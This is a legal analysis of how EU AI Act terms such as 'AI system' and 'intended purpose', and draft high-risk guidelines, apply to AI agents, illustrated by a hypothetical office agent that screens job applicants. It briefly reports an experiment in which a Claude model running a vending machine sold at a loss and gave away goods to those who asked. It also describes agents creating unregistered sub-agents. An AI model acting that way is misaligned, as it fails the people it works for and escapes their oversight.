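# How legal definitions written for classifiers apply to AI agents

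## How the law regulates AI systems, and what makes an agent different

Much of the law on artificial intelligence (AI) describes an AI system as one that takes in data and returns a prediction, a score or a recommendation. The most prominent example is the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), which governs the sale and use of AI in the EU and also binds foreign companies that sell there. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, before AI agents came into wide use. An AI agent pursues a goal through a series of steps it chooses itself, using tools to take actions outside the system, such as sending emails, issuing refunds or editing a company's database.

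The law applies the same terms to agents as to other AI systems. A company that sells an agent may have to declare its "accuracy", describe its "intended purpose" and work out when its "placing on the market" took place. The people who drafted these terms mostly had simpler software in mind. Some of the terms apply easily to agents, but others fit so badly that an agent falls outside the rule or its maker sees no way to comply.

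### Classifiers and agents

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of labels, such as "qualified" or "not qualified". The European Commission's *Employment*, a web page of draft examples for the AI Act, describes a typical case, a hiring tool that compares CVs with job descriptions and can sort candidates into categories such as "high fit" and "low fit". Recruiters use the result to draw up a shortlist and can override it. A tester can describe the sorting almost completely in advance, because the tool gives each CV one of a few known labels and nothing happens to the candidate until a person acts on that label. To measure accuracy, the tester runs the tool on CVs that experts have already labelled and counts how often the tool's labels match the experts'.

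An agent runs in a loop. Developers usually build one around a large language model, and a user gives it a goal in ordinary language. The model produces a plan and then a tool call, which is a request to other software, for example to search, send an email or make a payment. The program around the model carries out the request and returns the result, and the model revises the plan and makes another tool call. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer or someone stops it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes five properties that set agents apart: they break a goal into sub-tasks, call external tools, carry out intermediate steps without approval for each one, modify the world outside the software, and adjust the plan to what happened. The paper treats autonomy as a matter of degree, ranging from agents that ask for confirmation before every action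 to agents that finish the whole task unattended.

Most of the legal difficulty comes from the agent's loop, in which each action changes the surroundings that supply its next input. Nobody can therefore list the inputs beforehand, and two runs of the same task may take different routes to equally good results. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) uses a 2025 experiment to illustrate how such a system fails. The AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and adjusted the stock to what employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and ended the month at a loss. A later and better version, installed at the *Wall Street Journal*, lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. The sums were trivial and the models have since improved, but the pattern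 matters for the law because, as Gardhouse and colleagues stress, the failure did not lie in any single erroneous output.

Agents and classifiers overlap, since an agent can contain a classifier or do a classifier's job as part of a larger task. In a hypothetical example, a company builds an office agent on a language model licensed from another firm and sells it for any office task. A manager tells it to fill a warehouse vacancy, and the agent reads 200 applications, ranks them, sends rejections and books interviews. Nannini and colleagues describe recruitment agents already on the market that do nearly the same things through calendar, email and applicant-tracking software. Unlike the office agent, those products are sold as hiring tools.

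### A product safety law applied to software

The AI Act takes its method from the EU's rules on products such as medical devices and machinery. Under those rules, the legislature sets broad "essential requirements" and technical standards supply the detail. Before sale, the manufacturer shows that the product conforms and declares this with a CE marking. The method suits a finished object with a known use, made by one company and operated by another.

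The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices outright, such as indiscriminately scraping facial images to build recognition databases. Some systems carry only transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with a machine, and many others carry hardly any duties. High-risk systems carry the heaviest product duties, and Gardhouse and colleagues note that most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two routes into this category. Under the first, a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by the existing product laws listed in Annex I, or is itself such a product, and the product needs a third-party assessment. The second route covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. Recruitment is one of them, and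 the wording, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, includes systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". Whether a product sold for every office task falls under Annex III depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use that its provider describes.

Under the essential requirements in Articles 9 to 15, the provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, govern the data behind it, keep technical documentation, build in automatic record-keeping, give users adequate instructions, make human oversight possible, and achieve accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The process of demonstrating compliance is called the "conformity assessment". The provider of a recruitment system conducts it alone. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently require an outside assessor.

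The Act divides responsibility mainly between a provider and a deployer. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name, whether or not anyone pays for it. A deployer is whoever uses an AI system under their own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. The company that sells the office agent is its provider, and the manager's employer is its deployer. With a classifier, this division matches what each side controls, because the provider fixes the labels and tests the model, and the deployer chooses what to do with the results. The division is less clear with the office agent, because the manager used a single sentence to turn a general office product into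 one that selects people for jobs.

The Act also regulates the underlying language model. During the negotiations, lawmakers added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which the Act defines by their "significant generality" and their ability to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" competently. The model's provider has duties that grow with the model's capabilities, regardless of what anyone later builds on it, and a voluntary code of practice gives detailed guidance on meeting them. A developer makes an agent by connecting a model to tools. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent built on another company's model therefore involves two regulated objects, the model and the AI system, and often two providers with different duties. The firm that licensed out the office agent's model has duties under the model chapter, even though it may not know about the warehouse vacancy.

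Scholars disagree about how well this structure suits agents. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that it depends on the tacit assumptions that one can draw a boundary around a system when it goes into use, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that the people involved have clearly separate roles. They find these assumptions workable for conventional AI but "brittle" for agents. Nannini and colleagues are more optimistic about the text itself. They argue that the legislature deliberately left "agent" undefined and defined "AI system" by function so that the law would not need rewriting whenever the technology changed, and that the existing framework already addresses the risks of agents "in principle". Both positions concern the framework in general. Particular terms may still fail even if the framework is sound in principle, so each term has to be checked separately.

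### Where the law stands

The European Parliament and the Council, the EU's two legislative chambers, reached an informal agreement on the AI Act in December 2023. According to European Sources Online, Parliament endorsed the text on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its first bans have applied only since February 2025, the chapter on general-purpose models since August 2025, and most of the remaining rules since 2 August 2026.

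The high-risk duties are the main exception. They were to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for products under Annex I. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026)), moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to its preamble, the dates moved because the technical standards and the national authorities that would supervise compliance were late. Most of the standards are still missing. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records two missed deadlines and only one published standard, on quality management.

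So no company yet has to meet the requirements that matter most for agents, and no authority has had occasion to enforce them. Some agents will stay exempt for longer, because under the amended Article 111 a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin to apply comes under them only once its design changes significantly. Under the Omnibus, the date that counts is when the first unit went on the market, so later units of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) It is easy to say when a washing machine's design has changed, but the question may be disputed for an agent whose maker replaces the underlying model every few months. Even so, frequent changes of that size will probably bring most commercial agents under the duties fairly soon.

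The Omnibus also added the term "Agentic AI" to the Act. It appears under "emerging AI technologies" in a new annex of codes that indicate which types of system an outside assessor is competent to examine. The annex does not define the term, and the entry creates no duties specific to agents.

### Loopholes and impossible duties

A definition written for classifiers can go wrong on an agent by covering too little or by requiring too much. If it covers too little, it leaves a loophole, meaning that an agent can cause the harm the rule is meant to prevent but fall outside the rule's wording. For example, a rule might cover software that recommends whom to reject. An agent that sends the rejection without making a recommendation does the applicant the same harm, but the rule does not apply to it. A loophole is specific to one rule, so an applicant whom the AI Act does not protect may find some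 protection in another EU law. Nannini and colleagues list several that bind the providers of agents alongside the AI Act, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law.

An impossible duty is one whose wording covers an agent but which no available measure can satisfy. For example, a requirement to list every possible output before sale would be easy to meet for a classifier with two labels but impossible for an agent that writes its own emails. Expense alone does not make a duty impossible. If a provider can comply by removing tools from the agent or making it wait for approval before certain actions, and the product is still an agent, the duty is only hard, even if the product loses much of its appeal.

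A few qualifying words often determine whether a legal duty is hard or impossible to meet. The European Commission's online text of *Article 15* has several. High-risk systems must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The text sets no figure, so the level can vary with the use. The systems must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those that arise from their interaction with people or other systems. Read literally, this duty requires only what is possible, so nobody can breach it merely because no adequate technique exists. If a system keeps learning after sale, its developers must eliminate "or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs feed into its later inputs. Measures against attacks specific to AI, such as tampering with training data, are required "where appropriate".

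Other sentences in the same article are not qualified in this way. The instructions for use must declare the system's levels of accuracy. Systems must "perform consistently" throughout their lifecycle, though this phrase refers back to the appropriate level and may be somewhat flexible too. They must also be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties" to alter their use or outputs. The text does not add "as possible" to this duty and only lets the technical solutions fit the circumstances and the risks. If the Act contains impossible duties, they are most likely in these sentences.

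Under the European Commission's text of *Article 8*, high-risk systems must comply with all the essential requirements "taking into account their intended purpose" and the "generally acknowledged state of the art" in AI. A commentary from CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, treats these phrases as principles for interpreting the requirements that follow. The reference to the state of the art means that providers don't have to use methods that haven't been invented yet, but must meet a higher standard once a better method becomes common knowledge. The words "generally acknowledged" suggest established practice rather than one laboratory's newest result.

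It is unclear how much Article 8 excuses. On a generous reading, if the whole field lacks a reliable defence against some kind of attack, a provider who installs the best known defence has complied. On a strict reading, providers still "shall comply", so the state of the art affects how they meet a requirement, but a system that cannot meet it must stay off the market. Nannini and colleagues seem to take the strict view on at least one point, concluding that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace "cannot currently satisfy" the Act's essential requirements. This would in effect ban such agents, although the legislature never put them on its list of prohibited practices. The generous reading avoids this result, but it means that the worse the field is at controlling agents, the less the law requires of anyone who sells one. The European Commission's guidelines will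 not settle the matter because, as the Commission acknowledges, they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

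## The term "AI system": what counts as one system when agents use tools and other agents

### The seven elements of the definition

The AI Act's rules for AI systems apply only to software that meets the definition in Article 3(1). According to *Recital 12* in the Act's preamble, legislators wanted this definition to be "closely aligned with the work of international organisations". It differs little from the OECD's definition, quoted in Osmond and Jego's *Mind the Gap* (2026), a comparison of eleven legal and policy frameworks. The European Commission divides the Act's definition into seven elements in its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). The table gives the wording of each element from the Commission's online text of *Article 3* and applies it to the office agent.

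| Element | Wording | The office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | "a machine-based system" | It runs on computers. |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | It plans and acts after a single instruction. |
| Adaptiveness | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | It may learn from earlier tasks, but the word "may" makes this element optional. |
| Objectives | "for explicit or implicit objectives" | It works towards filling the vacancy. |
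| Inference | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Its language model learned from data how to produce text and tool calls. |
| Outputs | "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | It produces a ranking, emails and rejections. |
| Influence | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | It changes calendars, inboxes and the applicants' prospects. |

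Nannini and colleagues conclude that an agent satisfies every element of the definition, and Gardhouse and colleagues say that most agents count as AI systems. The European Commission takes the same view in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on its help site for the Act. The Act has no separate category for agents, and the Commission considers the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model "sufficient to cover" them. It reasons that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and usually has some form of interface. The interface matters because, under the Act's preamble, a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components to it. The Commission says it can hardly be more precise than "typically" because people use the word "agent" for different things, and it calls its views "only preliminary".

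Osmond and Jego object to the phrase "varying levels of autonomy" in Article 3(1). They argue that autonomy is not a matter of degree, because software becomes an agent when a developer runs a model in a loop with tools instead of using it to answer once. On this view, an older, smaller model that can change a database is more of an agent than the most advanced model that only writes text. This describes the engineering fairly, but every agent still falls within the definition because the threshold for autonomy is very low. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a system that needs a person to supply its input still qualifies if it produces the output by itself. Only software that people operate entirely by hand fails the test. Degrees of autonomy also have some use, since two office agents with the same loop may differ greatly in how often they stop to ask the manager. The objection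 is stronger as a criticism of what the definition omits. Osmond and Jego argue that the risk depends on engineering choices such as which tools an agent can reach and what it may do with them, and Article 3(1) mentions neither.

The Commission's explanation of "objectives" fits agents less well than the Act's own wording does. The guidelines describe explicit objectives as goals "directly encoded by the developer", for example a mathematical function that the system minimises. That suits a classifier, whose developer fixes its objective during training. But the office agent gets its goal from a manager, long after the developer has finished. It still qualifies as an AI system because Article 3(1) doesn't require the developer to set the objective.

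A more serious objection is that the definition covers outputs, whereas agents act. *Agents and the EU Act*, a blog post by the security company Netskope, reports that a lawmaker raised this objection and was later told at a hearing that agents "are covered". Netskope observes that the Commission never said whether an action counts as an output. Osmond and Jego raise a similar objection to the definition used by the US standards agency NIST, because an agent goes beyond making a recommendation and triggers other software without human review.

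The EU wording can still cover actions. The words "such as" leave the list of outputs open, and a tool call is text that the model generates, which makes it "content" (a word missing from NIST's list). Under the European Commission's guidelines, recommendations also become decisions if they are "automatically applied". The guidelines give self-driving cars as an example of AI systems, and a car that steers itself does more than advise. When the office agent rejects an applicant by email, it has therefore produced a decision in the Act's sense. The definition covers such actions, though duties that treat an output as something to score or withhold may still fit them badly.

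### Where one system ends

Article 3(1) helps a company work out whether it has an AI system, but not how many it has. In its guidelines, the Commission tells companies to look at a system's "specific architecture and functionality" but gives no method for deciding where one system ends and another begins. A hiring classifier rarely raises this question, because one company usually supplies a program with a model inside it. According to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), a single agent workflow may combine a model, coordinating software, a retrieval system, outside tools, user data and further services, all maintained by different parties.

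The boundary of the system determines what a provider has to test and document before sale. It also matters after an accident, because providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents once they can establish a causal link to the system. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that this link is difficult to establish when the harm arises from an interaction between the model, the tools and the setting.

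An agent's own components are the easiest to assign to a single AI system. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides an agent into a model, a "harness" and a "scaffold". The harness is the software that runs the loop and can pause it for approval. The scaffold gives the model access to tools and to extras such as memory. The office agent's provider sells all three together under its own name, so they belong to one AI system. The memory is also part of that system, but its contents build up at the customer's office, so the system's behaviour will depend partly on material the provider never sees.

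Osmond and Jego think the Act is hard to apply even to this inner layer. In their example, a company downloads a freely available model, wraps it in a loop and connects it to a live database, and they find no clear framework for attributing what the combination does. The boundary of the system still seems clear, because the company has developed a new AI system with someone else's model inside. The company is the provider once it puts the agent into service under its own name.

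Outside tools are harder to classify. Many are not AI systems, because they follow rules that people wrote. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a database that filters customers by what they bought last month. Gardhouse and colleagues call the makers of tools perhaps the "thorniest" part of the problem, since they are neither model providers nor system providers under the Act. The Act relies mainly on contracts between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers. This works for a calendar service that the office agent's provider chose in advance, but not for a background-check website that the agent finds halfway through the task, whose owner may never have heard of the provider.

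One answer is to hold the coordinating agent responsible for everything it uses. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats that agent as a proxy for its designer's intent and the "focal point for ultimate responsibility". Under this approach, the agent should reject false results from a tool, and the user keeps the final responsibility for relying on the whole chain. This gives an injured person somewhere to start, but it doesn't give the provider a way to check the tool. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that companies with formal duties may lack the technical access to carry them out.

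Agents can also delegate work to other agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes agents that create sub-agents for part of a task and often delete them afterwards, and others that create lasting copies with their own workflows. No register records them, and the person legally responsible may not know they exist. If the office agent starts three temporary copies of itself to read applications faster, it makes sense to treat the copies as part of the same product. It makes less sense to treat another firm's agent this way, because that firm chose its model, wrote its instructions and can change it without notice.

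*How to Count AIs* (2026) explores this problem with a story about a group of agents, some built on Anthropic's Claude and some on Qwen, a different company's model. They could count as separate agents because each has its own tasks and memory, or because they run on different models. They could also count as one because they act in concert. These tests can give different answers for the same group. The paper is about liability, so its count has to link each action to the right person. The Commission needs a count that shows which products are high-risk, and it has chosen a different test.

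### How the Commission treats linked systems

Paragraph 75 of the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 on high-risk systems covers several AI systems that form part of a more complex one. The Commission treats the whole configuration as a single AI system for high-risk classification if the parts' combined intended purpose or joint outputs "materially influence an individual decision". This is meant to stop companies from escaping the high-risk rules by splitting a product into harmless-looking parts. The paragraph expressly includes agentic systems that "coordinate and interact through linked actions", if those actions together serve "an intended high-risk purpose".

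Suppose the office agent's provider arranges for a second firm's agent to rank the applications. The office agent collects the CVs and passes them on, the ranking agent returns an ordered list, and the office agent rejects everyone below tenth place. Under paragraph 75, the provider could not claim the exemption in Article 6(3), which covers some narrow procedural and preparatory tasks, by arguing that its own product only moves files and sends emails. The ranking firm could not claim it either by arguing that it only prepares material for someone else's decision. The two agents together decide who gets an interview, and the provider connected them for that purpose. The ranking firm's case would be weak in any event, because the exemption excludes systems that profile people.

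Paragraph 76 limits the rule by letting procedural or preparatory functions keep the exemption if they are "genuinely separable" and don't feed outputs that materially influence an individual case. A tool that offers interview times to people already on the shortlist should pass this test, but one that extracts qualifications from CVs should fail if the ranking agent relies on them. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a blog by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the draft exempts software that organises information in CVs so that recruiters can search it. The same software could therefore be exempt in one company and part of a high-risk system in another, and its maker may not know which customers have connected it to a ranking agent.

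The rule is easiest to apply when someone has visibly assembled the parts. The appliedAI Institute's *The hidden first step of AI Act compliance* describes a large employer's human-resources platform in which one vendor supplies the CV screening and a third party supplies software that analyses video interviews. Employees reach the video software through the first vendor's platform. An authority could trace who connected the parts and see that both serve recruitment.

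Even then, paragraph 75 settles only the classification, not who has to test and document the combined system. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how responsibility is divided along the supply chain. The draft may also change. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July 2026 and promised a final version by the end of the year.

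### Agents that find each other

Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how much governance the interacting agents share. One organisation may govern every agent, or several organisations may have agreed on a set of rules. In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure and no central authority governs them. Paragraph 75 suits deployments in which an organisation has chosen the components or agreed to the connection, but an open environment may have no such organisation.

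Suppose the office agent's provider has made no arrangement with the ranking firm. The office agent searches an online directory, finds an agent that sorts documents by any criteria, and sends it the 200 applications. The effect on the applicants is the same as before. One phrase in paragraph 75 supports treating the two agents as one system, because their "joint outputs" materially influence who gets an interview. WSGR Data Advisor's summary also supports this, since it gives "AI agents providing data to a decision-making system" as an example of a combination and doesn't mention the condition that the linked actions serve an intended high-risk purpose.

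The rest of the draft makes that reading hard to defend. Under paragraph 75, the combined system is high-risk if its components "are configured as intended to be used" for a listed purpose. The European Commission adds in paragraph 77 that a system can't be high-risk under Annex III unless its intended purpose includes a listed use. Under paragraph 78, the provider must assess this before the system goes on the market, when the combination of office agent and ranking agent doesn't yet exist. If nobody configured or intended the combination, the rule probably doesn't apply, which leaves a loophole.

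Two arguments narrow the loophole. A provider that gives its agent a directory of hiring services has arguably configured the combination, even though the agent picks the service later. An authority could also assess each product alone. Under paragraph 12 of the draft, a provider that markets an agent for any office task, without consistently excluding hiring, has a high-risk system whatever other agents it uses. The ranking firm's agent could be high-risk for the same reason if the firm advertises that it can rank anything.

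Under this second route, the office agent's provider would have to answer for a ranking made by software that it never tested and that may change overnight. That duty is hard to meet, but the provider can limit the agent to services it has tested or make it ask for approval before it sends applications anywhere. Either measure removes some of the convenience that customers pay for.

The loophole remains when both firms clearly and consistently exclude hiring but the manager uses the office agent for it anyway. Neither firm intends a high-risk use, so there is no intended purpose to combine under paragraph 75. Nobody owes the warehouse applicants the duties that come with a high-risk recruitment system unless the manager's instruction turns the employer into a provider, which is a separate question under Article 25.

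Paragraph 75 also does little about harm from agents that share no purpose. Nugteren, in a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, describes how interacting algorithms temporarily wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value within minutes, although no individual system malfunctioned. Treating such algorithms as one AI system would make little sense when they serve different owners with different aims, and an assessor who examined each one alone might have found nothing wrong. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that managing this kind of risk requires information about the whole group of agents, which no single company can obtain. They suggest that the Commission's AI Office, or another central body, pool what companies already have to report under the Act.

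## Intended purpose: classifying a product by the use its maker describes

Whether the office agent is a high-risk system under Annex III depends on its "intended purpose", which Article 3(12) of the AI Act defines. Article 3(13) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which covers uses that the provider should expect even though they fall outside that purpose. The table gives both definitions in full, phrase by phrase.

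| Term | Wording, in order | The office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider" | The provider's plans count, and the manager's do not. |
| | "including the specific context and conditions of use" | "Any office task" names no context. |
| | "as specified in the information supplied by the provider" | An authority reads documents and need not guess at motives. |
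| | "in the instructions for use, promotional or sales materials and statements" | The user guide, the website and the sales pitch all count. |
| | "as well as in the technical documentation" | So do the design files, which customers seldom see. |
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse | "the use of an AI system" | Someone has to use the agent. A fault in it is not misuse. |
| | "in a way that is not in accordance with its intended purpose" | Hiring qualifies if the provider has excluded it. |
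| | "but which may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" | Managers who have an office agent will predictably try it on a vacancy. |
| | "or interaction with other systems, including other AI systems" | Another firm's agent might send it applications to sort. |

### A term from device law

The terms "intended purpose" and "reasonably foreseeable misuse" both come from EU product law. The Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 defines intended purpose as the use that the manufacturer describes on the label, in the instructions, in sales material and in the clinical evaluation. The 1993 directive it replaced had a similar definition. The Machinery Directive of 2006 defined reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the instructions that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". The AI Act added interaction with other systems as a possible cause of misuse, which makes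 the definition well suited to agents.

In 2012, the EU's Court of Justice held that equipment for investigating a process in the body is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. The case concerned BioSemi, a Dutch company that sold equipment for recording the brain's electrical activity. A German competitor, Brain Products, argued that BioSemi could not sell the equipment without certifying it as a medical device. BioSemi answered that it did not intend the equipment for medical use. Under the ruling, two identical machines can have a different legal status if their makers describe different uses for them.

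Classifying by stated use causes little trouble with devices, for two reasons. A brain recorder has few possible uses, so its stated and actual uses rarely differ by much. A false description also loses the manufacturer sales, because a hospital that needs certified equipment will buy it elsewhere. Neither reason holds for the office agent, because an employer can buy it for correspondence and calendars and get the ability to screen applicants at no extra charge.

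### Whether a stated purpose can track an agent's risk

The argument against using "intended purpose" for agents is that the law classifies a system by the use its provider states, but the use of a general agent depends on whoever instructs it. The provider's statement is therefore a poor guide to the risk. If two providers describe identical office agents differently, the law can classify one as high-risk and the other not, even though managers use both to reject applicants. Every step of this argument can be disputed.

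Providers cannot state whatever purpose they like. Article 3(12) covers sales materials and technical documentation as well as the instructions for use, so a provider that tells customers one thing and the authorities another contradicts itself in its own documents. Providers assess their own systems, but national authorities supervise the assessment. According to the European Commission, these authorities can evaluate how a provider has classified its system, order it to comply with the high-risk rules, and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid them. Under Article 3(12), however, the authorities can mainly check whether the provider's descriptions are consistent. If the documents all agree, the definition gives an authority little basis for substituting its own view of what the agent is for.

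The provider also influences how an agent is used, by choosing which tools it can reach and which requests it refuses. For example, the provider can make the agent easier to use for hiring by building in a connection to applicant-tracking software, or harder by having it refuse to compare candidates. The European Commission gives such measures some weight in its draft guidance on elections, where a general-purpose chatbot that refuses to give voting advice stays out of the high-risk category. Use in hiring is harder to prevent this way, because a manager can ask the agent to sort 200 documents by how well they match a description without mentioning a job.

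The problem is in one respect greater than this argument implies, because the agent may choose the use itself. Suppose the manager asks it to make sure the warehouse has enough staff by Monday. The agent could message a temp agency, change the rota, or pull old applications from a shared folder and rank them. Annex III lists both ranking applicants and allocating tasks to workers based on their individual behaviour, but neither the provider nor the manager specified either use. Article 3(12) does not provide for a purpose that comes from the agent's own plan.

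The strongest argument for classifying by intended purpose is that classification has to happen before sale, when nobody knows the actual use. The obvious alternative, classifying by capability, would make nearly every capable agent high-risk, because nearly all of them can read a CV. The European Commission rejects that test in a footnote on procurement in its draft, which says that a system for evaluating tenders is not high-risk merely because it could in theory evaluate a self-employed bidder. Purpose can also separate uses that carry different risks even though the technology may be nearly the same. Under the draft, software that compares a CV with a job advertisement is high-risk when recruiters use it to rank people, but not when applicants use it to improve their own CVs.

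The argument therefore fails for agents that companies sell as hiring tools, since "intended purpose" fits them as well as it fits a CV classifier. It is more persuasive for agents sold for no particular job. There, much depends on how the law treats a provider that describes its product broadly and doesn't mention hiring.

### Paragraph 12 and the broadly marketed agent

In paragraph 12 of its draft guidelines of 19 May 2026, the European Commission reads a broad description as including every high-risk use that the description does not name. Under this reading, almost every general agent becomes high-risk, and its provider must document uses it cannot list. If the Commission had read such descriptions as leaving those uses out, a provider could escape the high-risk rules by staying vague.

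Under paragraph 12, an authority would look at the instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, sales material and technical documentation, although Article 3(12) does not mention contracts or usage policies. If these materials present a system as "broadly applicable" to all kinds of work, without consistently restricting it or ruling out high-risk uses, its purpose "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases". The European Commission adds that this holds "in particular" where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do. A provider cannot exclude high-risk uses with a bare statement if the product's overall presentation, examples or positioning promote them. Any limits must be clear, concrete and coherent across all the materials.

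The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and thinks the presumption may be hard to rebut. It notes that many providers advertise general-purpose AI for human resources, recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions, all of which relate to Annex III. Excluding these uses in the terms of service may not be enough to avoid the high-risk classification.

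The table applies paragraph 12 to the office agent under three sets of marketing text.

| What the provider publishes | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "One agent for every office task", with nothing about hiring | High-risk | The description is broad and sets no limits, and hiring is an obvious use. |
| The same slogan, terms of service that forbid recruitment, and a website video of a manager shortlisting candidates | High-risk | The video promotes what the terms forbid. |
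| Documents that all limit the agent to correspondence, calendars and invoices, exclude every use in Annex III, and show no such use | Not high-risk | Hiring is outside the intended purpose and is at most foreseeable misuse. |

If a provider excludes recruitment but advertises its agent for staff appraisals, the agent is still high-risk because of the appraisals. A case between the last two rows is doubtful. The provider clearly excludes hiring in every document but keeps the slogan "for every office task". The word "every" contradicts the exclusion, so an authority could reasonably classify the agent either way.

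The bottom row also shows a loophole in paragraph 12. The provider has changed only its documents, and the manager can still type the same instruction and get the same ranking. Paragraph 12 concerns how providers describe their systems and does not require the agent to refuse anything. It prevents a provider from relying on a careless disclaimer, but one that edits its website thoroughly can still leave the high-risk category without changing the product.

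A provider's main duty to deal with "reasonably foreseeable misuse" is part of risk management under Article 9, which binds only providers of systems that are already high-risk. The duty therefore does little to solve this problem, even though a manager trying an excluded use is highly foreseeable. The maker of a declared hiring agent must consider that an employer might use it to choose whom to dismiss, but the maker of an office agent that excludes hiring has no such duty towards the warehouse applicants. A sentence excluding hiring in the provider's documents turns the manager's instruction from an intended use into misuse and removes most of the provider's duties.

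Providers that don't limit their agents face the opposite problem. The European Commission tells them in paragraph 11 to describe the system's functions "leaving no ambiguity regarding its scope and its intended use", and to describe the various contexts if there are several. A provider can't list everything an office agent might do, but it may not need to. Annex III is a closed list of uses in eight areas, so checking an agent against it is feasible.

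To comply, an agent that may hire people, score borrowers and grade exams needs suitable data, tests and instructions for each of these uses. Few companies could manage that for every use in Annex III, but a provider can avoid the duty by excluding the uses it has not tested. This will probably be the most common response. Paragraph 12 would then produce many careful exclusions but make few general agents safer for job applicants. Some providers might also build in refusals to make their exclusions credible.

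### What the consultation responses said

The AI Act required the Commission to publish final guidelines by 2 February 2026. The Commission had not published them by early December, and paragraph 12 was among the passages being strongly criticized.

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association, made the most direct objection. In its response to the Commission's questionnaire, *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), BSA argues that paragraphs 11, 12 and 90 together effectively abolish the category of general-purpose AI systems. It wants a system to stay outside the high-risk category if the provider clearly presents it as general-purpose and not specifically designed for high-risk uses. Responsibility would then pass to the customer who chooses such a use, since the provider may not effectively control that choice or even see it. In separate recommendations,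 BSA asks the Commission to delete the sentence about uses that are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable".

The text of Article 25, on customers who change a system's purpose, supports BSA. It mentions general-purpose systems that are not high-risk, so the legislature expected some to exist. It is also odd for the European Commission to place a use inside the intended purpose because the use is foreseeable, when the Commission says two paragraphs earlier that foreseeable misuse is by definition outside that purpose. But the two passages can be reconciled, because under paragraph 12 foreseeability matters only once the provider has failed to set consistent limits. A general-purpose system with such limits stays out of the high-risk category. BSA's alternative would let the provider in the top row of the table avoid that category by adding one sentence about design, while still using its slogan.

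In *Intentionality Unlocked*, EPD, a network of European pro-democracy organisations, welcomes the draft's broad scope and reads the passage on elections to mean that a general-purpose chatbot without safeguards can count as a voting-advice tool. It calls this rule "somewhat buried" and asks the Commission to state it openly and specify which safeguards are sufficient. The text supports that reading only weakly. In the same paragraph, the Commission requires a system to be "directed towards electoral influence, not merely be incidentally capable of it". A chatbot whose maker never mentions elections seems to fail that test, yet paragraph 12 would make it high-risk. If the Commission keeps both passages, a provider that mentions neither hiring nor elections could be treated as including hiring in its product's intended purpose but not elections.

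According to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*, the digital rights group CDT Europe asked the Commission to specify when a deployer that changes a system's purpose takes on the provider's responsibilities. BSA wants the same clarification for the opposite reason, because the software companies hope to hand over responsibility at that point. CDT Europe also argues that several of the draft's exclusions rest on too narrow a reading of Annex III.

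### Human approval and the moment of assessment

A provider cannot avoid the classification by having a person approve each rejection. In paragraph 70, the European Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change the purpose for which someone uses a system, so it does not affect whether the system falls under Annex III. Human oversight is also one of the requirements for high-risk systems. If oversight took a system out of the category, a provider could escape all the other requirements by meeting this one.

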